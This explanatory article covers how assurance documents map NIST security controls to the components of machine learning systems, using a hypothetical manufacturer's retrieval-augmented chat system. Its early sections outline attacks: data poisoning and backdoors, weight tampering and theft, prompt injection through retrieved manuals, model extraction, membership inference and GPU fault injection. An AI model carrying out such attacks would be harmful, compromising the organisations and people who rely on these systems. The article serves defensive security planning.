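# Mapping security controls to the components of machine learning systems in assurance documents

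## Security controls, AI systems and the documents that vouch for them

Security assurance documents explain how an organisation protects a computer system and why other people can rely on that protection. Their readers include auditors, government officials who must approve new systems and customers choosing a supplier, who usually cannot inspect the system themselves. Some systems use machine learning, in which a computer derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Their documents have more to cover: datasets, a trained model, the application around it and the hardware underneath. Each of these is a component, a part that someone can name, own, protect and assess separately. Mapping controls to components means recording which component each claimed protection acts on and who is responsible for it there.

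### Controls and assurance

A security control is a technical or organisational safeguard that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that people can get to it when they need it. US federal agencies take their controls from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which practitioners call SP 800-53. The current edition, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), groups the controls into 20 families, from access control to supply chain risk management, and each control has a short code.

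Least privilege (AC-6) limits each user, and each program running on a user's behalf, to the access that its assigned tasks require. A technician who looks up repair instructions can read the manuals but cannot edit them, and the program that makes the nightly backup cannot create new accounts. Protection of information at rest (SC-28) covers stored information, as opposed to information in transit or in use. An organisation might meet it by encrypting a disk, so that a thief who steals the drive cannot read the data, or by writing records to media that nobody can overwrite.

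Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. The SC-28 enhancement that calls for encryption has two, one for the information to protect and one for the "system components or media" that hold it. The organisation's answers become part of the control, and assessors judge the implementation against the completed sentence. Writing only "we encrypt data at rest" therefore leaves this control incomplete, because it doesn't name the disks or databases.

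Assurance is justified confidence that a control does its job. NIST describes it as "grounds for confidence" that the organisation has implemented its controls correctly and that they operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. The catalogue separates assurance from functionality, the protective features themselves. If an engineer encrypts a disk but keeps no record of it, the disk is secure but outsiders have no assurance that it is. If an auditor confirms the encryption and an administrator switches it off a week later, readers of the audit report may still be confident in the control, but their confidence is no longer justified. Some controls in the catalogue exist mainly to produce assurance. They generate evidence about how the system behaves and let the organisation trace that evidence to the elements that provide the protection.

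### How organisations choose and place controls

US federal agencies choose which controls in a catalogue a given system needs by following NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, whose current version dates from 2018. Its seven steps are prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor.

The organisation first assigns roles and decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then categorises the system by the harm that would result if its information leaked, changed or became unavailable. It uses this category to select controls, usually starting from a baseline, a standard set for systems of a given impact level. The organisation puts the controls in place and documents how. Assessors check whether the controls are present and have the intended effect. A senior official then weighs the residual risk, which remains despite the controls,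 and decides whether the system may operate. Monitoring continues for as long as it runs. The official takes responsibility for this risk but has seldom looked at the servers, and so relies on documents to make the decision.

Control allocation is the step between selecting a security control and implementing it, when someone decides where it goes. The practice is much older than AI. For a payroll system, encryption might go in the database and a lock on the server room door. In the 1970 Ware Report, a US Defense Science Board task force called computer security "a system design problem". It asked for hardware, communications, physical and personnel safeguards as well as software ones, and warned that "software safeguards alone are not sufficient". Allocation was a routine step by the time of NIST's *Guide for Applying the Risk Management Framework to Federal Information Systems* (2010).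 In the guide's final public draft, NIST told agencies to select their controls and then allocate them "to the various components of the information system".

### What machine learning adds

Allocation is easy to picture for a payroll system because programmers wrote down what each part does. A machine learning model's behaviour comes instead from its weights, the numbers it learns in training, so a person who can change the training examples can change the behaviour without changing any code. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), this dependence on data opens attack routes that traditional software does not face.

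Models are also hard to inspect. An assessor can use a checksum to confirm that a file of weights is the one its developer published, but reading the weights will not show everything the model might do with an untried input. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US research organisation MITRE for assigning controls by threat and system element, calls models "essentially opaque". It adds that training a large language model costs so much that most organisations will run one trained by others, with little or no means of determining the risk.

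Testing fills part of this gap, but a test in which no attack succeeded is evidence only about the attacks the testers knew. Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with modern cryptography, which often relies on algorithms with formal proofs of security under stated conditions. Widely used machine learning algorithms have no such proofs, and organisations adopt many defences because those defences appear to work in practice.

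The older catalogue still applies because a model is also a file on a server, which an intruder can reach by an ordinary break-in. NIST has chosen to adapt the existing controls to components such as training data and model weights, in a project titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. An executive order of September 2026 requires US agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

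### An example system and the attacks on it

A hypothetical manufacturer wants its technicians to be able to ask questions about factory machines in plain language. It downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for others to use. It then fine-tunes the model for this task by training it further on the company's maintenance records. The company also builds a searchable index of its equipment manuals. When a technician types a question into an internal chat application, software finds the relevant passages in the index and passes them to the model with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and it lets the company add a new manual without retraining the model. Everything runs on servers rented from a cloud provider and equipped with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the model's arithmetic.

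The system has five components: the base model, the fine-tuning data, the retrieval index, the chat application and the GPU servers. An outside developer made the base model, and the cloud provider owns the servers. The manufacturer assembled the other three.

An attacker can try to make such a system misbehave in several ways. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or changes training data. For example, someone with write access to the maintenance records could add false entries that teach the model the wrong bolt tension. Some poisoning creates a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. In model tampering, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning, the attacker changes the model itself, for instance by altering its weights before the manufacturer downloads them.

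Other attacks take place while the model is in use. Evasion means modifying an input so that the model gets it wrong. In a well-known case, researchers altered images of stop signs until a vision model classified them as speed limit signs. Evasion would matter more to the manufacturer if technicians could submit photographs of worn parts. Prompt injection exploits the way an application combines its own trusted instructions with untrusted text in a single prompt. A sentence in a supplier's manual could reach the model through the retrieval index, and the model could treat it as an instruction from the company.

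Other attacks target secrets. In weight theft, the attacker copies the weights from wherever the organisation stores them. The manufacturer's base model is free to download, so an attacker would need to steal only the fine-tuned copy. In model extraction, the attacker sends queries to the model and infers details of its parameters or architecture from the answers, without breaking in. Vassilev and colleagues list extraction as an attack class but not theft of the file, because they leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. An organisation writing assurance documents has to address both theft and extraction.

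Disclosure of training data happens when someone prompts a model with particular inputs until it reproduces material from its training. Kressel and colleagues offer a simple rule. If a model running on the organisation's own machines does not change while it handles sensitive information, that exposure cannot by itself cause a later leak. If the model does change, the organisation must treat it as sensitive information too. Fine-tuning changes the model, so by this rule the manufacturer's adapted model needs at least as much protection as the maintenance records used to fine-tune it.

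### The documents and their readers

By the time technicians start using the chat application, the manufacturer may have several kinds of documents about it, some its own and some from suppliers.

| Document | Contents | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| System security plan | The system, its boundary and how the organisation implements each required control | The official who authorises the system; assessors |
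| Assessment plan | The controls that assessors will check, and their methods | Assessors; the system's owner |
| Assessment report | What the assessors found, including controls that failed | The authorising official; the engineers who must fix the faults |
| Model card | A model's intended uses, performance and known limits | Developers and companies deciding whether to use the model |
| Bill of materials | A machine-readable inventory of components, with versions, suppliers and dependencies | Security and purchasing staff |
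| Assurance case | A structured argument, with evidence, that the system has a stated property in a stated setting | Regulators; executives deciding on deployment |
| Certificate | An outside body's statement that a product or organisation met a named standard | Customers |

The system security plan is the most important document in the federal process. According to NIST, an official who accepts the plan agrees to the set of controls in it. Assessors also start from the plan, and NIST publishes a companion volume of assessment procedures that match the catalogue. A certificate is far shorter and easier to compare across suppliers, but it gives customers the conclusion and little of the evidence.

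Machine learning researchers devised the model card in 2019 to help developers tell users about a model's errors, biases and limitations, not for security. In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) reviewed the literature since 2019 and found that the established formats for documenting models and datasets leave out security, as do most practitioners when they write such documents. Appel also cites a 2022 study by Liang and colleagues, which found that fewer than half of the models had a card and that fewer than a fifth of the cards had anything in the section on risks, limitations and biases. Habits may have changed since then.

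Low awareness is part of the cause. In interviews by Boenisch and colleagues, which Appel also cites, almost two thirds of machine learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, yet 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned. This affects the manufacturer because a model card may be the only document that comes with its base model, and the card may contain nothing about how the developer protected the training data or the weights. The manufacturer then has to write its system security plan around a component it knows very little about.

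## What counts as a component of an AI system

The manufacturer's staff listed five components, but they could have divided the system differently. For example, they could have counted the chat application and the retrieval index as one component, or split the GPU servers into chips, drivers and operating systems. The choice matters because an assurance document can tie a control only to a component that it lists.

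### Four published divisions

Kressel and colleagues divide a system into four elements. The environment is the operational setting, including the network, computing resources and storage. The AI platform is the application software, the AI software and the operating system. The AI model is the program that turns inputs into outputs, and AI data is what developers use to train and tune the model.

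Google's *SAIF risk map components*, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), sorts 12 components into four areas: data, infrastructure, model and application. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) uses the same areas in its Risk Map, a public catalogue of components, risks and controls, because the map was originally Google's. Google donated it in September 2025, according to *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025), an announcement from OASIS Open, the standards body that hosts CoSAI. CoSAI had already named the same four areas in June 2025, in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025).

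*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the US research organisation RAND, lists four elements for an organisation to secure when it begins to design a system: algorithms, data, human talent and compute (the machines that train and run models).

The fourth division comes from three Intel researchers. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) names eight types of asset that an attacker might try to read, change or withhold. Two of them, hyperparameters and validation results, rarely appear in other lists. Hyperparameters are the settings that developers choose before training, such as the number of layers in the model. Validation results are the findings from tests of the model, and they need protection because a record of the model's weak spots would help someone plan an attack.

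| Source | Parts | Purpose of the division | Where a GPU belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kressel and colleagues | Environment; AI platform; AI model; AI data | Choosing and assessing controls | Environment |
| Google and CoSAI | Data; infrastructure; model; application | Showing where risks arise as people build and use AI | Infrastructure, but with no component of its own |
| RAND | Algorithms; data; human talent; compute | Securing the design phase | Compute |
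| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | Inputs; outputs; output details, such as confidence scores; datasets; model parameters; validation or monitoring criteria; validation or monitoring results; hyperparameters | Working out which attacks a weakness makes possible | Nowhere |

### Components, assets, phases and suppliers

These lists mix several kinds of thing. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues define an asset as "a valuable object which requires protection". Some assets are valuable in themselves, and others because they protect something else, like the key to an encrypted database. Most components are assets, but some assets make poor components. The chat application's answers are an asset, since a wrong bolt tension could injure someone, but each answer exists only after a technician asks for it. The better component is the application that produces the answers, which the manufacturer can own,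 patch and assess. When the Intel researchers applied their method to a company's retrieval system, they too listed things an engineer could point to, such as the fine-tuning dataset and the database behind the search.

A lifecycle phase is a period in which people work on components. The same weights pass through training, storage and daily use. CoSAI considered drawing the model three times on its map, once for each phase, but drew it once, in the centre. Google's list does include some activities, such as "Training, Tuning, and Evaluation", but an assessor checking that activity would have to look at the servers, scripts and data involved.

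A supplier is an organisation that provides or runs components. In March 2026, agencies from eight countries, including New Zealand's NCSC, issued the joint guidance *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*. It has four chapters on data, models, software, and infrastructure and hardware, and a fifth on third-party services. The fifth overlaps with all the others because a third-party service can be anything from hosting data to running the entire AI system. For the manufacturer, "cloud provider" belongs in the owners column and "GPU servers" in the components column.

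### Four tests of a useful division

A division of an AI system into components is useful in an assurance document if it meets four conditions. It should cover the whole system, because a threat to a missing part will have no control mapped to it. Its parts should not overlap, because two teams that share a part may each assume that the other protects it. Each part should have an owner with the power to change it, and an assessor should be able to examine each part and reach a result.

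Kressel and colleagues describe their elements as a comprehensive set, meaning that every risk must be addressed in at least one of them. This allows overlap, and there is some. They define the model as a software program but put AI software in the platform, so the library that loads the weights could go in either. Ownership is also unclear, because the platform includes both the manufacturer's chat application and an operating system that the cloud provider may maintain. The division works best for assessment, because Kressel and colleagues supply interview questions for each element.

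CoSAI's map is stronger on ownership. It defines seven roles, such as model provider and application developer, to show who owns each control. But CoSAI also merges components that share the same risks and controls, even when different teams handle them, and gives training and fine-tuning as its example. In the manufacturer's case, an outside developer trained the model and the manufacturer fine-tuned it, so the merged component would have two owners who may have had no contact with each other.

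Only RAND treats people as a separate component, which is useful because staff can leak data or fall for a fraudulent email. This creates some overlap, because the instruction to restrict sensitive data by clearance level appears under both human talent and data. RAND also splits compute into on-premises and cloud, which closely follows who owns the hardware. Its four elements do not include the trained weights, which is reasonable for the design phase, when no weights exist. But a security plan for a finished system that used the same headings would have no obvious place for the weights, the system's most valuable file.

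The eight asset types describe data and models precisely but omit applications, hardware and staff. The omission is deliberate, because defenders are meant to add the types to a security analysis that already covers conventional hardware and software. Even so, when Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues analysed a programming agent, they had to list its execution environment and credentials, which fit none of the eight types. The types also have no natural owners. For example, "dataset" covers both the manufacturer's fine-tuning records and its equipment manuals, which different departments probably keep.

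### Hard cases

Documents that a system retrieves at run time often cause confusion. The equipment manuals are never used to train the model, so they are not AI data as Kressel and colleagues define it. Yet Kressel and colleagues also list unvetted changes to "training and operational data" as a threat, and place some of the controls for it under AI data. They place all their controls against prompt injection through retrieved documents under the AI platform. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues count retrieved text both as a dataset and as part of the input. Both labels are correct, but at different times, because a manual is stored data until the software copies a passage from it into a prompt, and that passage is then part of the input. The manufacturer can resolve the confusion by listing the index as a component and giving it an owner who decides which manuals go in.

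A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the application adds to every question. The Intel researchers class it as an input, along with the user's own words. Both do enter the model as input, but this classification puts text that the company wrote in the same category as text that anybody might type. In *Focus on Agents*, an extension of SAIF for systems that take actions, Google treats system instructions and user queries as separate parts and calls it critical to keep them apart. Kressel and colleagues suggest a separate access role for people who write prompt templates. This also supports separating the system prompt from user input, because the role makes sense only if a person can own the template.

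None of the four lists includes small fine-tuning adapters. An adapter is a file of extra weights that engineers train for one task and load alongside an unchanged base model. If the manufacturer fine-tuned with an adapter, its copy of the base model would still match the developer's published checksum, and everything learned from the maintenance records would be in the adapter. Listing the two files separately lets the company restrict access to the adapter without restricting the base model, which is already public. However, an assessor must test the two together to learn how the system behaves.

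Checkpoints are copies of the weights that the software saves during training. A late checkpoint can be nearly as good as the finished model, and so nearly as useful to a thief, though engineers may think of checkpoints as temporary files. Kressel and colleagues mention them as a safeguard against power failures. Google includes checkpoints under model storage, which is part of infrastructure, but lists the model itself in a different area. A security plan can treat all the copies as one component if it records the location of each and applies the same controls everywhere.

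Some applications use a second model to filter out harmful questions or answers. This filter is both a control and a component that needs its own controls. Google lists safety classifiers among an agent's auxiliary models and warns that attackers could exploit their vulnerabilities to reach the larger system. If the manufacturer bought such a filter and recorded it only as a protection for the chat application, nobody would have reason to ask who trained it or who can replace its weights.

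An agent's memory holds facts and context from earlier sessions. It resembles a dataset, but the system writes to it during use, without an employee approving each entry. Google warns that a malicious entry can keep affecting later sessions, and that poor separation between users can expose one user's information to another. An assessor cannot usefully approve the contents, because they may change within hours, but the rules for what the agent may store and who can read it back are stable enough to test.

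### Weights that have memorised sensitive records

Memorised data is the most difficult case because training encodes part of the dataset in the weights, making it part of the model as well as data. This is awkward to record. In the Intel paper's summary of what attackers can reach at each stage, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues mark the dataset as not present in deployment, but they include it in their list of assets for that stage, "implicitly, through model".

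Suppose some of the manufacturer's maintenance records describe injuries to named technicians, and only three safety officers may open them. If the company fine-tunes its model on the full set, anyone who can use the chat application may be able to get information from those records, including people who lack permission to open them in the database. The database's access control still works, and its log shows nothing unusual. Deleting a record later does not remove whatever the model's weights retained of it. A security plan that protects "the data" only in the database would miss this exposure, even if every statement in the plan were accurate.

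New Zealand's NCSC lists three attacks of this kind, all of which work even when the model no longer has access to the original data. Training data extraction recovers the content. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training set, which can be damaging on its own if the set consists of injury reports. Model inversion gives more general insight into the data. Google cites research suggesting that scanning the model's answers for verbatim repetition may not be a sufficient defence.

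Under SAFE-AI's rule, a model changed by exposure to sensitive information becomes sensitive itself, so the label moves with the data. Kressel and colleagues connect this rule to the Bell-LaPadula model, a formal account of access control under which sensitive information should not flow from a high-security environment to a lower-security one. Software teams usually promote code in the other direction, from a loosely guarded development environment to a well-guarded production one. A model fine-tuned on live records in production therefore cannot go back to the developers' test machines, although sending it there to investigate a fault would seem routine.

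A strength of the rule is that the manufacturer doesn't have to measure how much its model memorised, and failed attempts at extraction could not prove that it memorised nothing. The drawback is considerable over-protection. For example, a model fine-tuned on 10,000 routine entries about lubricant and one medical note must be handled as the note requires.

An organisation can reduce that burden by changing the data first. New Zealand's NCSC recommends removing unnecessary details, anonymising records, generating synthetic ones or using differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record. It cautions that these methods reduce the harm from extraction attacks but do not prevent them. The SAFE-AI rule has no exemption for these methods. If the manufacturer removes the names and injuries before training, it can fairly argue that the model was never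 trained on sensitive information. That argument is harder to make if the manufacturer applies differential privacy during training, because the training software processes the original records.

The other half of the rule is that a local model which does not change cannot leak what it has handled. This is true of the weights but can mislead readers about the system. Google points out that application logs may store entire conversations, including retrieved documents. Companies may also keep those conversations to retrain the model. The manufacturer's logs are therefore a component too. If they are used in the next round of fine-tuning, the weights will change and the new model will need the stricter label.

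### The cost of coarse and fine divisions

Dividing a system into more components makes its security plan more work to maintain. Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls that AI may affect. With their four elements, whoever writes a security plan has at most 400 combinations of control and element to consider. With the 12 components on Google's map, the maximum would be 1,200. Many combinations will be irrelevant, but someone has to decide which ones, and check again whenever an engineer adds a filter or an adapter.

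Coarse divisions take less work but hide more detail, and hardware is the clearest example. New Zealand's NCSC names hardware separately in its overview but combines it with infrastructure in the shortest of its technology chapters. This is mostly reasonable, because AI systems run on broadly similar hardware to other systems and face most of the same risks. However, the specialised chips have their own drivers and firmware, the low-level software built into a device. The guidance recommends enforcing signed firmware and verifying the machine's software as it starts up.

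GPU firmware is easy to overlook because it doesn't fit clearly under one component heading. Kressel and colleagues treat GPUs as part of the environment, but they list the same eight controls for missing firmware updates under both environment and platform. The manufacturer and its cloud provider could each assume that the other is responsible. Google's description of infrastructure begins with secure hardware, but none of the four infrastructure components it lists is hardware. One control in Google's framework calls for "hardware components" that are secure by default, but the map has no component to attach it to.

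The omission can affect the model directly. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to cause errors that briefly alter the weights while the model is running. The file on disk would not change, so its checksum would still match.

A reasonable rule is to split a part when its pieces have different owners, hold information of different sensitivity or need different tests, and otherwise to leave it whole. The manufacturer would list GPU firmware separately from the software its own staff install on the servers, because the cloud provider updates the firmware and only the provider can show that it is genuine. All the equipment manuals could share one entry if the same person approves them.

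## Assigning controls by threat and system element

Once the manufacturer has listed its components, it has to decide which controls each one needs. In SAFE-AI, Kressel and colleagues take one threat at a time and list the controls that matter for it in the environment, the AI platform, the AI model and the AI data. The manufacturer's security plan can then connect each control to the attack that makes it necessary. The plan would not show this connection if the manufacturer simply worked through the NIST catalogue from beginning to end.

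### From a threat to the security plan

Most of the threats come from ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI, compiled from real attacks and demonstrations by security researchers. It describes techniques, such as poisoning training data, and groups them under tactics, which are an attacker's aims at a given stage, such as getting into a system or stealing from it. It also suggests mitigations, but these are not a set of controls that an organisation could put in a security plan. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), which compares several approaches to AI risk, rates ATLAS as specific about attacks but lacking a control layer. SAFE-AI adds one using the controls in SP 800-53.

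SAFE-AI's threat table has 40 rows. Each row names a threat and includes a paragraph on the "AI concern", which is what the threat means for an AI system in particular. For denial of service, the concern is that AI needs expensive, specialised computing, which an attacker can tie up with a flood of questions or with a few that take a lot of computation to answer. The row lists the relevant controls under each element, though some elements may be blank. The same control can appear under several elements, which Kressel and colleagues call "normal and expected". The last two columns give the residual risk and a related ATLAS technique. For denial of service, the residual risk is that the service may still become slower or more expensive to run.

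The organisation adds the AI threats and concerns to its system security plan, alongside the usual risks, and records there how it will implement the controls. Assessors add questions to their assessment plan, choosing from the interview questions that Kressel and colleagues supply for each control and element. SAFE-AI changes only the prepare, select and assess steps of NIST's seven-step risk management process. It treats the other four, including implementation, as largely unaffected.

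### What a filled cell claims

The method is easier to examine as a relation between three sets. Let T be the 40 threats, E the four elements and C the 100 controls that SAFE-AI covers. The threat table is a set of triples, R ⊆ T × E × C, where (t, e, c) belongs to R if control c is relevant to threat t at element e. Each cell of the table contains all the controls for one threat at one element.

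Readers can easily confuse R with two other sets, which describe a particular system. I contains the pairs (e, c) for which the organisation has put control c in place at element e. F contains the triples (t, e, c) for which the control at that element actually reduces the threat. A control has to be in place before it can work, so every triple in F has its pair in I. No other relationship between the three sets is guaranteed, because a relevant control may be missing, a control that is in place may fail, and a control that works may be absent from R because nobody thought to list it.

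A filled cell could therefore mean that the control is relevant there, that someone has implemented it there, or that it is effective there. For example, SAFE-AI lists least privilege as a relevant control for preventing loss of the model, and this listing is the same for every reader. If the manufacturer writes that only two engineers' accounts can overwrite the fine-tuned weights, it is claiming that the control is implemented. If it writes that this restriction keeps attackers from overwriting the weights, it is claiming that the control is effective. The second claim would be false if both engineers had the same weak password, even though the control had been implemented.

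SAFE-AI claims only that the controls in each cell are "relevant", and Kressel and colleagues could not know which controls a reader has installed. The residual risk column comes closest to a claim about effectiveness. For power supply attacks, for example, SAFE-AI states that proper planning should leave little risk. This is a general judgement about the effect of proper planning and does not show that any particular organisation has planned properly.

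*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the mapping in stronger terms, stating that SAFE-AI provides "a pathway from threat identification to operational countermeasure". This is fair if the pathway includes implementing and testing the controls. If the manufacturer only copied the table into its security plan, the plan would contain pages of control codes but nothing about the manufacturer's own system.

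The cells also don't show whether a control blocks an attack, records it, or limits the damage. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), which connects NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to a different set of controls, does label each link with a type and a strength. One governance item "intersects with" a control at strength 8 and is a "subset of" another at strength 10. These labels describe how closely two texts correspond, so they too are about relevance. But adding labels such as "prevents" or "detects" to SAFE-AI would let the manufacturer see whether a row contains any control that could stop the attack.

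### The row for loss of models

In SAFE-AI, the threat "loss of models" is the malicious destruction or corruption of a model. The row for this threat contains ten different controls, which appear 19 times in total.

| Control | Environment | AI platform | AI model | AI data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access enforcement (AC-03) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Separation of duties (AC-05) | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Least privilege (AC-06) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
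| Event logging (AU-02) | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Content of audit records (AU-03) | | | ✓ | |
| Access restrictions for change (CM-05) | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Least functionality (CM-07) | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Fail in a known state (SC-24) | | | ✓ | |
| Out-of-band channels (SC-37) | ✓ | | | |
| Tainting (SI-20) | | | ✓ | |

Kressel and colleagues don't explain each cell, but the concern and the interview questions suggest their reasons. Access control, particularly over write access, is the main defence given in the concern.

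Controls in the environment limit who can reach the storage and by what route. Least functionality closes network routes and protocols that nobody needs. The organisation also needs a way to prevent anyone from bringing in an unauthorised model through out-of-band channels, which are routes outside the normal network, such as a drive that someone carries into the building.

The platform is the software people use to change the model. Its controls include a log of what each person did and separation of duties, which prevents an engineer who prepares an update from also approving it.

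The model has nine of the ten controls, which makes sense because it is the target of the attack. However, one of them, tainting, fits poorly. Tainting means marking information so that its owner can tell if it has been taken. It could help the manufacturer recognise a stolen copy of its weights, but it could not restore deleted weights. Tainting is more useful against model exposure, a separate threat whose row also includes it.

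The data column contains only least privilege. Deleting the maintenance records would not damage a model that has already learned from them, and data loss has its own row.

The residual risk is that access control does not stop insiders, who already have access, and that corruption could go unnoticed. Kressel and colleagues refer readers to the row on insider threats for more controls. They do not refer readers to backups, although a backup is the obvious remedy for a deleted model. System backup (CP-09) appears under all four elements in a separate row on the limits of backup systems. Someone at the manufacturer who looked up only the loss of models would miss it.

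The row's link to ATLAS is also loose. The row cites "Erode Model Integrity", which MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes as feeding a model adversarial inputs that degrade its performance, so that its owner gradually loses confidence in it. An attacker could do that through the chat window, without write access to the weights. The column lists only "related" techniques, so this is not strictly an error. But if the manufacturer used the ATLAS identifiers to check which attacks it had covered, it would count this one as covered by controls aimed at something else.

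### One control, four sets of questions

Least privilege applies to all four elements in this row, but an assessor must examine something different in each. Kressel and colleagues give 12 questions about it: three for the environment, five for the platform, and two each for the model and the data.

| Element | What the questions cover | What the manufacturer would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The permissions of each role; the permissions of plugins | Which of its own and the cloud provider's staff can log in to the GPU servers |
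| AI platform | The same, and also what the chat plugin can reach and whether the language model has too much autonomy | That the chat application cannot open the injury reports |
| AI model | Which roles have access to the model; what permissions the model has | Who can copy or overwrite the fine-tuned weights |
| AI data | Which roles have access to the training data; what permissions protect it from disclosure | Who can edit the maintenance records before the next round of fine-tuning |

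A control may be applied well to one system element and poorly to another. The manufacturer could restrict the GPU servers to three administrators and still let every technician edit the records that will train the next model. A security plan that only states "we apply least privilege" would hide this difference.

Least privilege already covers programs as well as people, including a plugin that searches the equipment manuals, so the questions about plugins and autonomy do not extend the control.

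Most of the suggested answers are templates with blanks, such as "Permissions for each of the groups are [XYZ]". They specify what kind of information the assessor should collect but not what would count as good enough. A few go further. For example, the answer on detecting poisoned data in a model describes a procedure in which the organisation builds a test set that people have checked, compares the model's results with it, traces the source of any deviation and reports it to the security office.

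Some interview questions don't match their controls. The signed components control (CM-14) is about digital signatures, which show who produced a piece of software and that nobody has altered it since. Its only question is how the organisation installs patches, so an assessor could follow the script and never ask about signatures. The data questions for access enforcement include how the organisation approves access to the chat "in the AI data", but a dataset has no part in approving that access. This looks like a platform question that someone copied into the next column. Assessors therefore need to read the control as well as the script, and even good interview answers are only one form of evidence.

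### Where the 100 controls fall

SAFE-AI also includes a control list, which shows which controls apply to which elements but omits the threats. The list should contain a pair (e, c) whenever (t, e, c) is in R for some threat t. It contains 219 of the 400 possible pairs.

| Element | Controls marked, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Environment | 64 |
| AI platform | 81 |
| AI model | 36 |
| AI data | 38 |

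Only 17 controls, including least privilege, system backup and protection of information at rest, apply to all four elements. More than half of the controls (54) apply only to the environment, the platform or both, while 11 apply only to the model, the data or both.

Much of the work of securing an AI system is therefore ordinary computer security. One reason is that the software and servers around a model, not its file of weights, check passwords and keep logs, so many of the controls that protect the model operate there. Another is the choice of catalogue, since NIST published this edition in 2020 for information systems in general.

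The counts do not measure importance. Identification and authentication of staff has three entries on the list because its two requirements for multi-factor authentication have their own codes. Provenance (SR-04), the record of where something came from and who has changed it, has one entry but may matter more to a company that downloads its base model from the internet.

### Mismatches in the tables

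The row for model poisoning is the weakest. It covers changes to a model's code, objective functions, parameters or training data, and the possible attack surface is described as very large. The row recommends controlling access to models and data, testing continually, and recording normal performance for later comparison. Yet it contains only one control, supply chain controls and processes (SR-03), listed under the model. The residual risk column warns that access controls will not eliminate the threat from insiders, but the row lists no access controls. It also lists no controls for testing or baseline configuration. The row for model exposure, by contrast, has controls in 36 places.

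An organisation that implemented every row of the table would still restrict access to its models, because other rows require it. The problem arises when someone looks up only one threat. If an executive asked what protects the fine-tuned model from poisoning, a security team answering from the table would name a supply chain process. The matching interview question is about how the organisation tracks the model's chain of custody. The discussion might never cover the possibility that an engineer could alter the weights on the company's own servers after delivery.

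SAFE-AI assigns six controls to indirect prompt injection, in which malicious instructions arrive in a document or web page. All six are under the platform, and they include least privilege, system monitoring and input validation. This placement is reasonable because the application that puts retrieved text into prompts is part of the platform, and the equipment manuals fall outside SAFE-AI's definition of AI data.

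But the manufacturer could also reduce the risk earlier, by controlling who may add manuals to the index. Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that injected prompts can come from any uncontrolled data source, and three of their interview questions about data cover how the organisation scans for, detects or prevents indirect prompt injection. An assessor who used the threat table to choose questions would omit those three.

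Event logging (AU-02) has a similar problem. The control list marks it for the environment, the platform and the model, but not for data, but the interview questions include one on which events the organisation logs when people access or use AI data. That question is sensible, because a log of changes to the maintenance records might be the only way to find out who inserted a false bolt tension. The control list and the questions differ on where about 20 of the 100 controls apply. In most of these cases, there are questions for an element that the list leaves blank. It is more worrying when the list marks an element and there are no questions for it. For example, the list marks acquisition strategies, tools and methods (SR-05) for all four elements, but there are no questions about it for the model or the data, so an assessor could finish the interviews without asking how the company chose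 its base model.

Provenance is the most serious mismatch. The threat table lists it twice under data, against supply chain attacks and against bias, but the control list does not mark it for data at all. An interview question about dataset provenance appears under a different control, supply chain policy and procedures (SR-01). A security team that built its plan from the control list alone could record where its model came from but not where the training data came from.

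Some of the text is also written for a particular setting. The concern about content manipulation is specific to Google DocumentAI, a product for reading documents, and the row on evading a model refers to forms that bypass an "IRS gatekeeper", meaning the US tax agency. Other organisations face these threats too, but the manufacturer would have to rewrite these rows around photographs of worn parts or scanned manuals.

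### How far the existing baseline fills the gaps

The best defence of the tables is that nobody should use them alone. Kressel and colleagues wrote SAFE-AI for organisations that already follow NIST's process and so have baseline controls in place, and they call their assessment criteria "supplemental". On this view, a blank cell means only that AI adds nothing special there, and the usual controls still apply.

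A column in the control list shows which baselines contain each control, so readers can check how much this defence covers. If the manufacturer has adopted the moderate-impact baseline, it already has 78 of the 100 controls. Seven more, including penetration testing, are only in the high-impact baseline, and the other 15 are in no baseline.

The defence works fairly well for model poisoning. Access enforcement, least privilege, control assessments and baseline configuration are all in the moderate baseline, and event logging is in every baseline, so the missing entries are a fault in the row but probably not a gap in the system's security. The defence fails for data provenance, which is one of the 15 controls that no baseline includes, along with signed components and tainting. If SAFE-AI leaves these controls out, the manufacturer will not find them in the baseline either.

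A baseline requires the system to have event logging but does not specify which parts need it, which is what the manufacturer turned to SAFE-AI to learn. A company could satisfy the baseline by logging every visit to the chat application and nothing that happens to the training data. Because the baseline does not specify where a control applies, blank cells in the SAFE-AI tables are also ambiguous. A blank cell might mean that the control is irrelevant to that part of the system, that the baseline is sufficient or that someone overlooked the control, and the tables do not show which.

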